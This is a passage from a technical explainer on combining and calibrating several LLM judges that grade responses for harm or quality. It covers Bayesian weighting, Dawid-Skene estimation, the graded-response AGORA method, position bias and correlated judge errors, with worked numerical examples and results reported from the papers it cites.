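Noise variances are even harder to estimate. Suppose two judges have independent, normally distributed noise with equal variance. With 50 labels, the ratio of their estimated variances will fall between about 0.57 and 1.74 in 95% of samples. With 200 labels, the range narrows to between 0.76 and 1.32.

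For yes/no judges, the precision of the estimated catch rate depends on how many harmful responses are labelled. Measuring a catch rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 harmful responses. If 5% of responses are harmful, that means labelling over 1,200 randomly chosen responses.

Dividing the labels among categories multiplies all these requirements. Fifty labels spread over ten categories leave five in each, and the smallest offset worth correcting rises from 0.06 to 0.20. Five labels also give almost no information about a slope, so evaluators often use partial pooling across categories.

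### Weighting or calibration?

Researchers can use human labels to improve a merged score, either by setting the judges' weights or by calibrating the score, which means adjusting it to match the labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested both methods on pairwise comparisons, where each judge picks the better of two answers.

Li's Bayesian aggregator is a "one-coin" model, which describes each judge by a single accuracy. If a judge was right on c of n labelled pairs, its vote shifts the log-odds of the answer it prefers by

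ln[(c + 1) / (n − c + 1)]

A judge that was right on 80 of 100 pairs gets a weight of 1.35, and one that was right on 60 gets 0.40. A judge that was right on only 30 gets −0.83, so its vote counts against the answer it chose. For the same accuracy, the formula gives a weight closer to zero when the judge was tested on fewer pairs. A judge that was right on 3 of 4 pairs gets 0.69, while one that was right on 75 of 100 gets 1.07.

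Harm grading needs a two-coin model, which estimates a judge's false alarm and miss rates separately, because the two rates differ. In the audit by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier was 97% accurate, so a one-coin model would give each of its verdicts a log-odds weight of about 3.5. But the classifier caught only 56% of harmful responses and flagged about 1% of harmless ones. Its "harmful" verdict should therefore raise the log-odds of harm by ln(0.56/0.01), or about 4, while its "harmless" verdict should lower them by only 0.8.

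After combining the votes, Li adjusts the resulting probability with a logistic correction and then with beta calibration, a curve with three parameters. An optional last step turns the probabilities into sets of answers with guaranteed coverage. Li tested these steps on JudgeBench (350 pairs, 38 judges), RewardBench (2,985 pairs, 104 judges), RewardBench 2 (1,865 pairs, 174 judges) and LLMBar (419 pairs, 53 judges). Many of the judges were reward models, which score answers for use in training. Li randomly split each benchmark in half 100 times, using one half for calibration labels and the other for testing.

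The main measure was log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. It is zero for complete certainty in the right answers and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. On RewardBench 2, the calibrated full panel scored 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. Li concludes that evaluators shouldn't discard judges just because they are weak.

The ablations separate weighting from calibration:

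| Method | JudgeBench, before → after calibration | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.568 → 0.023 | 0.348 → 0.020 | 0.629 → 0.021 |
| Bayesian, all judges | 1.218 → 0.016 | 0.411 → 0.006 | 1.454 → 0.006 |
| Bayesian, top five judges | 0.583 → 0.019 | 0.214 → 0.007 | 0.679 → 0.013 |

If the reported results are accurate, calibration produces nearly all of the improvement, and Bayesian weighting removes 30% to 70% of the small loss that remains. Without calibration, the Bayesian method is worse than a majority vote because it treats dozens of similar judges as independent evidence. On JudgeBench, it assigned at least 90% confidence to its answers on 87% of the pairs, but only 78% of those answers were correct.

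However, the calibrated figures look too good. On JudgeBench, beta calibration raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. The calibration curve uses only the share of votes, so the votes would have to separate the two classes perfectly, which is hard to believe. It is much more likely that nearly all the labels belong to one class, perhaps because the better answer is always labeled 1. A method could then reach 100% by giving the same answer every time.

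Another result suggests the same thing. More flexible calibration curves reached a log loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest value possible under Li's limits on the probabilities. Li attributes this to memorising the calibration set, but memorising one set of pairs wouldn't produce near-perfect predictions on a different set.

If the labels are all of one class, the calibrated figures mostly measure how close each method came to constant certainty, so they are poor evidence for keeping weak judges or for Bayesian weighting. The accuracies before calibration don't have this problem, and they are higher with weighting than with a majority vote, at 73.9% against 70.4% on JudgeBench and 93.6% against 90.2% on RewardBench.

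Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*. They used seven judges and included every pair in both orders, so the two classes were equally common. They calibrated each merged score with an increasing curve and measured its squared error on new items. The last column shows ridge regression, which learns one weight per judge and keeps the weights small.

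| Benchmark | Labels for fitting | Average | One-coin weights | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.184 |
| SummEval | 800 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| Arena100K | 400 | 0.231 | 0.229 | 0.231 |

Once the average is calibrated, weighting makes almost no difference on RewardBench or Arena100K, but it makes a large difference on LLMBar, which includes deliberately misleading answers. On LLMBar, the average scored about the same as always predicting 50%, which gives 0.25. The best single judge did better, at 0.219.

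SummEval is the closest of the four to harm grading, because judges rate one summary at a time and their ratings are compared with human ratings. The one-coin method did slightly worse there than simple averaging, probably because it reduces each five-point rating to a yes or no. Ridge regression, which keeps the full ratings, did best. Whether weighting is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the judges differ and whether the model suits the format of their scores.

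Zhu and colleagues also measured how the number of labels affects the choice of method. On LLMBar, the error of the best simple method fell from 0.221 with 20 fitting labels to 0.183 with 300, while on RewardBench 50 labels did as well as 800. They also compared the simpler methods with a table that has a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, clearly in 11. In an additional safety test with all seven judges, 21% of new items had a combination of verdicts that was absent from the calibration labels.

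They suggest using about a quarter of the labels to choose judges, half to fit the methods, and a quarter to choose between them. Other splits gave almost the same error.

### Agreeable judges

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied a leniency that most judges share. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models.

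Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so their overall accuracy still looked high. The researchers wanted to estimate the share of valid feedback from each model, and they measured the largest error across models:

- A majority vote was wrong by up to 14.8 percentage points. Much of this came from missing or badly formatted verdicts, and repairing the data cut it to 4.8.
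- A minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges do, was wrong by at most 2.8 points.
- A regression that corrects each judge's error rates was wrong by 1.2 points when the researchers used five of the six labelled datasets for calibration.

The veto's good result depends on errors cancelling. It rejected 31% of the invalid feedback and 4.5% of the valid feedback, or about 6.5% of all feedback, which is close to the 7.5% that was truly invalid. But only about a third of the feedback it rejected was invalid. A similar rule in a safety evaluation could give a nearly correct attack success rate while flagging mostly the wrong responses. The researchers also used the labels to choose the threshold of four votes.

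The regression applies the offset-and-slope model to whole datasets. If a judge accepts a share p of valid feedback and a share q of invalid feedback, and a model's true share of valid feedback is g, the judge should accept

q + (p − q) × g

With p = 0.96 and q = 0.75, the slope is 0.21, so an error of one point in the judge's acceptance rate becomes nearly five points in g. The method reduces this error by fitting all 14 judges and all 14 models together. Its largest error without any labelled data was 15.8 points, and one labelled dataset was enough for it to match the veto.

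The errors of 1.2 and 2.8 points aren't quite comparable. Calibrating on five datasets leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, whereas 2.8 is the worst of six. Even without the judges, guessing that each model's share equals the mean of the other five would be wrong by only 2.3 points on average, so the judges roughly halve the error.

The five datasets contain about 5,000 pieces of feedback, which took about 200 person-hours to label, according to AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the Singapore team's own summary. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. For safety judges these rates often differ, as the audits of responses from different models showed.

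### How many labels a judge can save

An evaluator who only wants one system's rate of harmful responses could skip the judges and label a random sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that using the same labels to calibrate a judge can give a more precise estimate, because the judge can then grade a very large test set. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels this can save.

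They start from a standard method called prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's average verdict over all responses and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones. In its best form, it is as precise as human labelling alone with the number of labels multiplied by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes/no verdicts, no unbiased method using the same data can do better. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in human ratings, so even unlimited judge scores would be worth only about 9% more labels.

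Their main theorem covers judges that are no better than the model they grade. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most 0.5. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

In a safety evaluation, the model's success rate is its share of safe responses. The condition therefore holds whenever the judge gives at least as many wrong verdicts as there are harmful responses. For example, a judge that is 96% accurate is subject to the limit if 97% of the responses are safe. As AI systems get safer, judges must become more accurate to stay equally useful.

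Judges that avoid the condition don't always save more human labels. In the audit by Wan and colleagues, 4.6% of responses were harmful and the HarmBench classifier was wrong on about 3%. Given its correlation with the human labels, using it would still make each human label only as informative as about 1.6 labels without a judge. Llama Guard 3, which caught far more of the harmful responses, would raise that to about 2.7.

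Dorner and colleagues found savings below a factor of two in nearly all their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots. With yes/no verdicts, the only exceptions were strong judges grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the saving stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models. If a judge makes only half as many mistakes as the graded model, the limit rises from two to four.

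Merging several judges doesn't remove the limit, because the merged score still correlates with the human labels only to some degree. A better merge helps by raising that correlation. The regression by Jain and colleagues can save more human labels because it reuses error rates learned from other models, but its estimate is biased if the judges behave differently on the new model.

The limit applies to a system's average score. It doesn't restrict how much calibration can improve the scores of individual responses, and a small sample of human labels can't provide those individual scores.

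## Estimating the judges' parameters without human labels

An evaluator without human labels can still learn about the judges by comparing their scores. If their errors are independent, the judges that agree most with the rest of the panel are probably the most accurate. The evaluator can use this agreement to estimate how noisy each judge is and how steep its slope is relative to the others, but can't use it to detect an offset that the whole panel shares.

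### Why agreement is informative

If two judges have independent noise, their scores rise and fall together only because both depend on the true score. Under the offset-and-slope model, the covariance of their scores is

covariance of judges j and k = αⱼ × αₖ × V

where V is the variance of the true scores. Three judges have three such covariances, which is enough to isolate each judge. For judges D, E and F from the earlier example,

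α² × V for judge D = cov(D, E) × cov(D, F) / cov(E, F)

With V = 9 and a large sample, the covariances are 7.2 for D and E, 9 for D and F, and 7.2 for E and F, so the formula gives 9. Judge D's scores have a total variance of 10, so the remaining 1 is D's noise variance. The same steps give noise variances of 1 for E and 4 for F, which are also correct. Two judges wouldn't be enough, because one covariance can't determine two slopes.

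In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) prove the equivalent result for yes/no verdicts, where the slope is the judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate. They assume that more than half of the judges are better than chance and that the judges are conditionally independent, meaning that among responses with the same true label, one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's.

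According to *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), advisers who haven't communicated, or algorithms built on different principles, can be nearly independent. However, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that LLM judges often have overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. The next section covers the errors they share as a result.

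Agreement is also easy to misread. Passonneau and Carpenter note in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing, and that accurate annotators can have low kappas when one category is rare. For example, if 5% of responses are harmful and two judges are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, their kappa is only 0.25. A low kappa is therefore not enough reason to discard the judges.

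### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate errors in patient records when the patients' true answers are unknown. Applied to LLM judges, the model assumes that each response has a hidden true label, that each judge has its own error rates, and that the judges' labels are independent of one another given the true label.

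If an evaluator knew the true labels, the error rates would be easy to count. If the evaluator knew the error rates, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each label. The algorithm alternates between these two calculations:

1. Start with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate the share of harmful responses and each judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate from the current labels.
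3. For each response, multiply the share of harmful responses by the probability of each judge's verdict if the response is harmful. Do the same for harmless. The harm probability is the first product divided by the sum of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. From the second round on, the labels are probabilities, so a response with a harm probability of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a harmful response and 0.4 of a harmless one.

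Suppose judges P, Q and R grade 100 responses. The table groups the responses by which judges flagged them as harmful.

| Flagged by | Responses | Majority vote | Harm probability after one round | Final harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 10 | harmful | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| P and Q | 5 | harmful | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| P and R | 4 | harmful | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Q and R | 4 | harmful | 0.60 | 0.23 |
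| P only | 3 | harmless | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Q only | 5 | harmless | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| R only | 28 | harmless | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Nobody | 41 | harmless | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The majority vote labels 23 responses harmful and 77 harmless. Judge P flagged 19 of the 23 and 3 of the 77, which gives it a first estimated catch rate of 0.826 and false-alarm rate of 0.039. The rates are 0.826 and 0.065 for Q, and 0.783 and 0.364 for R.

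Now take the four responses that Q and R flagged but P didn't. The two products are

harmful: 0.23 × 0.174 × 0.826 × 0.783 = 0.0259

harmless: 0.77 × 0.961 × 0.065 × 0.364 = 0.0175

so the harm probability is 0.0259 / (0.0259 + 0.0175) = 0.60. Further rounds lower it to 0.23, because R turns out to flag about 40% of harmless responses and P turns out to be the best judge. The algorithm overrules the majority on these four responses.

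The algorithm's final estimates of the catch and false-alarm rates are 0.92 and 0.04 for P (true rates 0.90 and 0.05), 0.77 and 0.10 for Q (0.80 and 0.10), and 0.67 and 0.40 for R (0.70 and 0.40). It estimates that 21% of responses are harmful, and the true share is 20%. These estimates are close, but the example's counts are the rounded averages for judges with those true rates, and chance would add much more error in a real sample of 100 responses.

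With only three judges, the evaluator can't use the model's fit to check its assumptions. Three yes/no verdicts have eight possible combinations, so the data contain seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven parameters. It can usually reproduce the counts exactly, even if the judges' errors are correlated. With four judges there are 15 independent frequencies and nine parameters, so the fit provides some check on the assumptions.

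According to Passonneau and Carpenter, a judge that flags the same share of harmful and harmless responses has no influence on the result. A judge that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the algorithm reverses its verdicts. If too many judges are always wrong, though, the algorithm can't identify which ones are right.

The result also depends on the starting point. Each round increases the likelihood of the observed verdicts, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is only locally the best, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Spectral Methods meet EM*. To address this, they calculate the starting error rates from how groups of judges agree, and they prove that one further round is then enough for nearly optimal accuracy under mild conditions. A simpler approach is to try several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

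Evaluators who use existing code should check how it sets the share of harmful responses. The version in *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) fixes this share at 50%. That suited one of the paper's tasks, in which exactly half the answers were hallucinated, but harmful responses are usually much rarer. With the final error rates from the example, a 50% share would raise the harm probability of the four disputed responses from 0.23 to 0.53.

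Sun and colleagues tested this version on three tasks: spotting hallucinations, spotting untruthful answers, and predicting which of two answers people prefer. They used one panel of small judges and one of larger judges for each task. Dawid-Skene was more accurate than a majority vote in all six cases, but never by more than 0.8 percentage points, and it beat the average of the judges' probabilities in only three. Some of its gain on the preference task came from correcting judges that favoured whichever answer came first. When the researchers removed that bias by showing the answers in both orders, averaging the small judges' probabilities was more accurate than Dawid-Skene (66.8% against 66.5%). They had also used a few labelled examples to remove small judges whose accuracy was close to chance, so the test wasn't entirely label-free.

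### What the scores alone can't reveal

Suppose an evaluator has a set of true scores, offsets and slopes that fits the judges' scores well. Add a constant c to every true score, and subtract αⱼ × c from each judge's offset. Judge j's expected score for response i becomes

(βⱼ − αⱼc) + αⱼ(θᵢ + c) = βⱼ + αⱼθᵢ

which is what it was before. The noise hasn't changed either, so the two versions make any possible set of scores equally likely. No method can choose between them from the scores alone, however many responses the judges grade.

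For example, judges D, E and F have offsets of 0, 1 and −2 and slopes of 1, 0.8 and 1. For a response with a true score of 5, their expected scores are 5, 5 and 3. If the true score were 7 and the offsets were −2, −0.6 and −4, with the same slopes, the expected scores would still be 5, 5 and 3. With a harm threshold of 5.5, the response is harmless in the first case and harmful in the second.

The scale has the same problem. Doubling every true score's distance from zero and halving every slope leaves the expected scores unchanged, so we can estimate only the ratios between slopes from the judges' agreement. The calculation for judge D gave α² × V = 9, which fits either a slope of 1 and a true-score standard deviation of 3 or a slope of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 6.

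Without human labels, software separates the judges' shared bias from the true scores by adding an assumption. It might set the mean true score to zero, treat one trusted judge as unbiased, or set the panel's average offset to zero. A Bayesian prior on the true scores has the same effect. These choices produce a definite answer, but the data don't support one choice over another. If the whole panel scores 0.2 too high, a method that assumes an average offset of zero will give estimates that are 0.2 too high, as the simple average does.

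The Dawid-Skene algorithm can estimate a false-alarm rate of 10% for every judge only if the false alarms fall on different responses. If every judge flags the same refusals for mentioning bombs, the algorithm treats those refusals as harmful and underestimates the judges' false-alarm rates.

Yes/no verdicts alone also can't determine which class is the harmful one. In the example with P, Q and R, an equally good solution has 79% of responses harmful, with P flagging 4% of the harmful responses and 92% of the harmless ones. Ba and colleagues, who used Dawid-Skene as a baseline, chose the solution that agreed better with the majority votes. This is reasonable when most judges are better than chance, but it's risky on contested responses to attacks like those in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues.

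The evaluator can estimate the missing parameters with a small number of human labels. After estimating the judges' relative slopes and noise variances from their agreement, the evaluator merges the scores and regresses the merged score on the labels. The labels are then used to estimate one offset and one slope for the whole panel, rather than three parameters for each judge. With judges D, E and F, 25 error-free labels would give an estimate of the panel's offset for an average response with a standard error of about 0.15 on the 0 to 10 scale.

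### A model for ordered ratings

Neither approach suits ratings from 1 to 5 very well. The straight-line model assumes equal steps between ratings, while Dawid-Skene treats the five ratings as unrelated categories, so it ignores that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

The graded-response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969 for test scores, keeps the order without assuming equal steps. It gives each response a position θ on a continuous scale and gives each judge a set of increasing thresholds t₁, t₂ and so on. With the ratings numbered from 0, the probability that a judge gives a rating of k or higher is

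P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − tₖ)))

Here α is the judge's discrimination, which measures how sharply its ratings respond to θ. The probability of a particular rating is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula.

Suppose a judge has a discrimination of 2 and thresholds of −2, 0, 2 and 4. For a response with θ = 1, the probabilities of ratings 0 to 4 are 2%, 10%, 38%, 38% and 12%. A more lenient judge, whose thresholds are all 2 higher, has the same probabilities in reverse order and most often gives the response a 1 or a 2. The model can therefore treat a 2 from the lenient judge as a sign of more harm than a 2 from the first judge. It can also describe a judge that uses only part of the scale, which a model with only an offset and a slope for each judge can't do.

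A noisy judge has a lower discrimination α, because the model has no separate noise variance. The α here therefore corresponds to α/σ in the straight-line model.

### How AGORA estimates and merges

In *AGORA*, released in November 2026, Junhyung Ahn uses this model to merge LLM judges' ratings without human labels. Like Dawid-Skene, the method alternates between two steps. One step calculates a probability distribution over θ for each item from all the judges' current parameters, and the other re-estimates each judge's discrimination and thresholds from those distributions. The method assumes that the true scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, one of the arbitrary choices described above. If an evaluator fitted the model separately to two AI systems, the average θ would be about zero for both, even if one was far more harmful. The evaluator should therefore fit the model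 to all the systems' responses together.

A prior stops unreliable judges from gaining influence by chance. AGORA uses a regularised horseshoe prior, which puts a lot of probability near zero but also allows large values, up to a soft limit. This shrinks the discrimination of an uninformative judge almost to zero and barely changes that of a good one. In Ahn's tests, removing the prior made little difference on ordinary panels. When he added two judges whose ratings were another judge's flipped around the middle of the scale, the prior raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.527 to 0.535 on one benchmark and from 0.663 to 0.680 on another. AGORA doesn't allow negative discriminations, so it can ignore a reversed judge but can't flip its ratings back and use them.

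The merged result is the posterior mean of θ, which is approximately a weighted average. Each judge's weight is α² times a factor for how informative its ratings are near that item's position. The α here corresponds to α/σ in the Bayesian consensus estimator, so these weights play the same role as α²/σ² in that estimator.

Finally, AGORA converts θ back to the original rating scale by taking the plain average of the judges' expected ratings. This restores the panel's average leniency, so if every judge rates harm one point too low, the merged rating will also be about one point too low.

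AGORA needs fewer parameters than Dawid-Skene when the scale has several levels. With K possible ratings, AGORA has K parameters for each judge, made up of one discrimination and K − 1 thresholds. Dawid-Skene needs a table with K² cells for each judge, one for each combination of true category and rating. For five judges on a five-point scale, AGORA has 25 parameters and Dawid-Skene has 125 cells, of which 100 can vary freely because each row must add up to 1. In one of Ahn's tests with 50 items, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations.

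This advantage disappears for yes/no verdicts. With K = 2, both methods have two free parameters per judge.

### How AGORA performed

Ahn tested AGORA on three benchmarks with human ratings: SummEval (1,600 news summaries), Topical-Chat (360 dialogue responses) and WMT22 (19,725 English-to-German translations). The judges in the main panel were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7-Flash and Nemotron 120B. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between merged scores and human ratings, where 1 means both rank the items in the same order. The columns for 50 items show averages over 50 random subsets.

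| Method | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, all | SummEval, 50 items | Topical-Chat, 50 items | WMT22, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.416 | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.402 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.538 | 0.674 | 0.418 | 0.545 | 0.672 | 0.400 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.541 | 0.674 | – | – | – | – |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.695 | 0.423 | 0.529 | 0.678 | 0.399 |
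| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.705 | 0.426 | 0.550 | 0.696 | 0.409 |

AGORA had the highest correlation in every column, but it beat the simple average on the full benchmarks by only 0.035, 0.033 and 0.010. Dawid-Skene was almost as good on the full SummEval benchmark but lost most of its lead over the average with only 50 items. Label-free inverse-variance weights achieved over half of AGORA's gain on SummEval but almost none of it on Topical-Chat. Weighting each judge by its average correlation with the other judges worked better, with correlations of 0.550 and 0.686, and needs only a few lines of code.

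This panel suits weighting unusually well because it combines one good judge with several of the weakest of Ahn's 14 candidates, although he chose it by model name before looking at any human ratings. On Topical-Chat, the four open-weight members had the lowest correlations of all 14. Claude alone scored 0.531, 0.700 and 0.417 on the three benchmarks, slightly better each time than the simple average of all five judges.

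Ahn also drew 30 random panels of five judges from the 14 candidates, and these give a better idea of what to expect from a typical panel. With 50 items, the average correlations were:

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.510 | 0.715 | 0.442 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.501 | 0.703 | 0.423 |
| AGORA | 0.518 | 0.718 | 0.442 |

Dawid-Skene was worse than the simple average on all three benchmarks, and AGORA was at most 0.008 better. With 100 or 200 items, AGORA was still at most 0.010 better than the average. On the full panel of 14 judges, which is more balanced than the main panel, AGORA scored 0.577 on SummEval and the average scored 0.572.

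None of the three benchmarks concerns safety. In a typical safety evaluation, most responses are harmless, so nearly all the ratings may be at the bottom of the scale. AGORA's assumption of normally distributed true scores would then fit poorly. Rank correlation also can't detect a shared offset, so these results don't show whether the merged ratings are accurate enough to use with a harm threshold. Ahn says AGORA is not meant to replace human judgement in high-stakes decisions.

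### Predicting when weights will help

An evaluator can get some idea, without labels, of whether a panel's judges differ enough for weighting to help. AGORA includes a statistic called agreement dispersion. To calculate it, take each judge's average rank correlation with the other judges, then divide the standard deviation of these averages by their mean:

δ = standard deviation of the judges' average correlations / mean of the judges' average correlations

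If five judges have average correlations of 0.60, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20, their mean is 0.48 and their standard deviation is 0.147, so δ is 0.31. If the averages are 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50, δ is only 0.08.

Across 60 random panels with 50 items each, AGORA's gain over the simple average was larger when δ was larger (rank correlations of 0.73 on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat). Ahn also added up to eight fake judges that gave random ratings, which raised δ to about 1.1. On SummEval, the simple average's correlation fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. An evaluator who suspects that some judges are useless therefore has good reason to use weights, or at least to drop those judges.

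There is no universal cut-off for δ. On SummEval, AGORA beat the average on all six random panels with a δ of at least 0.29. On Topical-Chat, it did so on 14 of the 15 panels with a δ of at least 0.15.

A low δ means that the judges agree with each other to a similar degree, which could be because they are all accurate or because they all make the same mistakes. A high δ can also be misleading, because a judge that recognises a kind of harm the others miss may have the lowest average correlation and get the least weight. Ahn's 14 judges didn't generally show this problem, since AGORA's weights had rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.82 with the judges' agreement with people. The weights are therefore useful for choosing which judges to check first, but an evaluator should look at a low-weighted judge's disagreements before removing it.

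### Learning about bias by swapping answers

Evaluators can sometimes identify a bias without labels by changing something that affects the bias but not the truth. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, do this for judges that choose the better of two answers, A and B. Such judges often favour an answer because of its position. If θ is the judge's preference for A based on quality and β is its bias towards the first position, the log-odds of choosing A rather than B are

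2θ + 2β when A comes first

2θ − 2β when A comes second

Adding the two log-odds and dividing by 4 gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives β. For example, a judge that chooses A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second has log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41, so θ is 0.45 and β is about 0.25. Without the position effect, it would choose A 71% of the time. As with a shared offset, data from only one order can't separate the judge's preference from its bias, because adding a constant to θ and subtracting it from β leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

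BayesJudge combines this with human ratings, which it also treats as fallible. In a simulation, its estimate of one judge's β settled at 1.40, when the true value was 2.0, so it got the direction of the bias right but underestimated its size.

Zhang and colleagues recommend small panels whose judges have opposite biases. They base this on another simulation, in which a pair of judges with opposite position biases had an error of 0.082, compared with 0.089 for a panel of three. They write that the pair outperformed every single judge, but one of the biased judges had an error of 0.078 alone. Opposite biases may also be hard to find in practice. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash all favoured the second answer when the researchers tested them on summaries, although DeepSeek's bias was close to zero. Haiku's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of these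 it chose the second answer both times.

A judge that grades one response at a time has no answers to swap, but an evaluator could swap the order in which the prompt lists "safe" and "unsafe" to check whether the judge prefers whichever label comes first. A judge that is too lenient in both versions would look unbiased on this test, so measuring its leniency still requires human labels.

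## Dealing with errors that judges share

LLM judges often make the same mistake on the same response. For example, several may pass a dangerous answer because it is polite. Averaging reduces such errors only a little, and subtracting an offset doesn't remove them because they affect only some responses.

### The effective number of judges

Take J judges whose offsets and slopes the evaluator has already corrected. Each has noise variance σ², and the noise of any two judges has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their scores is made up of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

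variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

As the panel grows, this falls towards ρσ² and never goes below it. Independent judges would have a variance of σ²/J, so the panel carries as much information as this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the evaluator adds.

| Correlation ρ | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Limit |
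|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

The 0.391 row uses the average correlation Kohli measured among nine judges. A tenth judge of the same kind would raise the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 2.21.

Bayesian weighting does not improve on simple averaging here, because judges with the same noise and the same correlations get equal weights. The estimator can still make the stated uncertainty more accurate. With nine judges and ρ = 0.391, the true standard deviation of the average is 0.68σ, but a formula that assumes independence gives 0.33σ. Intervals from that formula are about half as wide as they should be, and with a weak prior, a 90% interval contains the true score only 58% of the time.

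### Measuring the correlation

An evaluator with a calibration set can correlate the residuals (each judge's scores minus the fitted line) for every pair of judges. For yes/no verdicts, the evaluator can code each verdict as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlate those values instead. Two problems can inflate these correlations.

One cause of correlated errors, specific to yes/no verdicts, is that one class is harder for both judges. Suppose that 20% of responses are harmful and that two judges each miss 40% of these and flag 1% of the harmless ones. Even if their errors are independent within each class, the errors have a correlation of 0.30 across the whole set. The Dawid-Skene model already allows for this by using separate error rates for the two classes, so evaluators should compute the correlation separately for harmful and harmless responses.

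Mistakes in the human labels also make judges' errors look correlated, because every judge appears to be wrong on the same mislabelled response. For two judges with slopes of 1 and independent noise of variance 1, the residuals have a correlation of 0.47 if the true scores have variance 9 and the label errors have variance 1. Labels from two people can correct this, just as they correct the slope and the noise variance. The covariance of two judges' noise equals the covariance of their scores minus αⱼαₖ times the covariance of the two people's labels.

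### Weights for correlated judges

When some judges share more errors than others, the best weights are no longer equal. Let Σ be the table of noise covariances, with each judge's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between judges elsewhere. Write the scores, offsets and slopes as columns of numbers y, β and α. The estimator then becomes

posterior mean = [λ₀μ₀ + αᵀΣ⁻¹(y − β)] / [λ₀ + αᵀΣ⁻¹α]

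posterior variance = 1 / [λ₀ + αᵀΣ⁻¹α]

where Σ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse of Σ. If every covariance is zero, this is the same as the formula for independent judges.

For judges D, E and F with the shared error from the earlier example (standard deviation 1), the full formula gives an estimate of 5.70 instead of 5.99. Its stated standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 1.14, and the probability that the response is above the harm threshold of 5.5 falls from 75% to 57%. The estimate is only slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 1.14 instead of 1.18, because no weighting can remove an error that all three judges share equally.

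The relative weights change when only some of the judges share an error. For example, if three judges each have a noise variance of 1, and two have noise with a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent, the best weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. The merged score then has a variance of 0.47, only slightly lower than the 0.51 from a simple average, even though two of the judges are strongly correlated.

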